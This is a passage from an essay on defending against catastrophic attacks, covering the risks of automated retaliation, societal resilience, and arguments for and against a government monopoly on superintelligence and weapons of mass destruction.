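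Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes if it makes enough decisions. If it checked a million events a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would raise ten false alarms a day. Disconnecting a laptop for an hour after each one would be a nuisance, but shutting down a power station each time would be worse than many attacks. Automation therefore suits responses that do little harm and are easy to reverse. For example, during a sudden fall in American share prices in May 2010, an exchange's computers paused trading in an important contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover soon afterwards.

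An automatic counter-attack is far more dangerous. Attackers often work through other people's computers, so a system that struck back at the apparent source might disable a hospital whose computers the attacker had used. If two states used such systems, each might treat the other's response as a new attack, and the conflict could grow before any official understood it. Stanislav Petrov had time to doubt the warning in 1983, but a machine built to retaliate within seconds would leave no time for doubt. Governments therefore have good reason to keep people in charge of anything that could start a war, even if that makes the response slower.

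### Surviving what gets through

No combination of these measures would stop every attack, so Schneier considered resilience the best answer available. A hospital that keeps paper records can keep treating patients after its computers fail. A city with reserves of food and clean water has more time to repair its networks.

The people who keep essential services running especially need protection. If Esvelt is right that about 10 per cent of Americans do such work, the United States would need good masks and other equipment for about 34 million people. The equipment would also help in a natural pandemic, as would the vaccines and hospital preparations that Gronvall wants governments to spend more on. These measures are therefore easier to justify than ones that help only in an attack.

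Resilience also requires governments to keep paying for things that may lie unused for decades. Several large donors cut their funding for pandemic preparation in 2025, only a few years after COVID-19. If attacks keep getting worse, no single improvement is enough. For example, if the damage one attacker could do doubled every three years, a society that doubled the loss it could absorb would gain three years before it had to do so again. That is why Schneier doubted that resilience would do more than gain time.

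### Whether anyone should hold a monopoly

If defence can never be complete, governments could try to make sure that almost nobody has the most dangerous weapons. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues for this. Its author expects the American and Chinese governments to take over the first laboratories that build superintelligence, and thinks they would then have to stop anyone else from building it. Other people could still use AI, for example to discover medicines, but only versions that the authorities had checked and restricted.

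Two claims support this conclusion. First, defenders must be able to stop every kind of attack, so one cheap weapon with no defence against it would defeat them, however well they had prepared for the others. Second, the threat of retaliation becomes less reliable as more people acquire such weapons, because sooner or later one of them will not care about the consequences. Both claims are persuasive if such a weapon is possible, but nobody knows whether it is. A monopoly, however, would certainly take power away from almost everyone.

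The essay's author thinks that most people might still live well. Superintelligence could make goods so cheap that even a ruler who cared only slightly about others could afford to support everybody. Rulers who cared about the public could protect it by threatening to use their own weapons if other rulers tried to harm it. But this would be a balance among a few armed rulers rather than a full monopoly, and ordinary people would depend on at least one ruler being willing to risk a catastrophe for their sake.

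A commenter on the essay rejected this hope. He argued that many people want power over others more than they want to help them, and that the powerful have usually exploited those who could not fight back. He credited firearms with making democracy possible, because a peasant could learn to kill a knight with one. In his view, the poor had always been economically useful, but only their ability to do harm protected them from exploitation, so he considered cheap offence-dominant weapons "a good thing". He pointed to North Korea, whose government can threaten other countries with nuclear weapons while its own people cannot threaten it in a similar way.

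He is right that benevolent rulers are a poor substitute for rights that people can defend, but his history is too simple. Absolute monarchs and colonial armies had guns too. A peasant with a gun could also threaten a knight but couldn't kill everyone in the village. A disease that spreads by itself would probably kill many of the ruler's subjects before it reached the ruler, who could hide from it. That would make it a bad weapon for people demanding better treatment, though it would suit someone who wanted everyone dead.

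People can also restrain rulers in less violent ways, such as voting them out, going on strike or refusing to carry out orders. Amodei worries that AI could free dictators from depending on human helpers. That would remove some of this restraint even if private citizens kept their guns, and spreading weapons of mass destruction would not restore it.

Some people who fear the spread of superintelligence more than its concentration make a more hopeful case for a single ruler. They argue that past rulers did much of their harm because they feared rivals, needed their subjects' labour or believed false reports from frightened officials. They think a ruler with complete security and an honest superintelligent adviser would have none of these problems and might become kinder over time. This is possible, but nobody has held such power, so there is no direct evidence. The contest to gain it might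 also favour ruthless people, and a ruler who did not improve could stay in place indefinitely.

A monopoly would leave only one actor with the means of mass destruction, but no one else would be able to react to what that actor did. Hart pointed out that even the strongest man is vulnerable when he sleeps, but a ruler guarded by AI systems would not be. Rival states might sabotage such a project before it succeeded, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but afterwards they could neither interrupt the ruler's attacks nor punish them.

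Having fewer actors is not necessarily safer. If each of 1,000 groups had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the yearly risk would be about 10 per cent. A monopoly would reduce that risk only if whoever held it had a lower yearly chance of causing a catastrophe than the 1,000 groups combined.

Bostrom suggests limiting this danger by dividing control, at least over surveillance. The system would work only if several independent bodies agreed, and officials would see only the information they needed. This would make abuse harder, but it would also make legitimate use slower and less reliable. If five bodies had to approve each action, and each independently approved 95 per cent of justified requests, all five would approve only about 77 per cent of them. Each approval would also add delay, and there might be only a few hours' warning of an attack.
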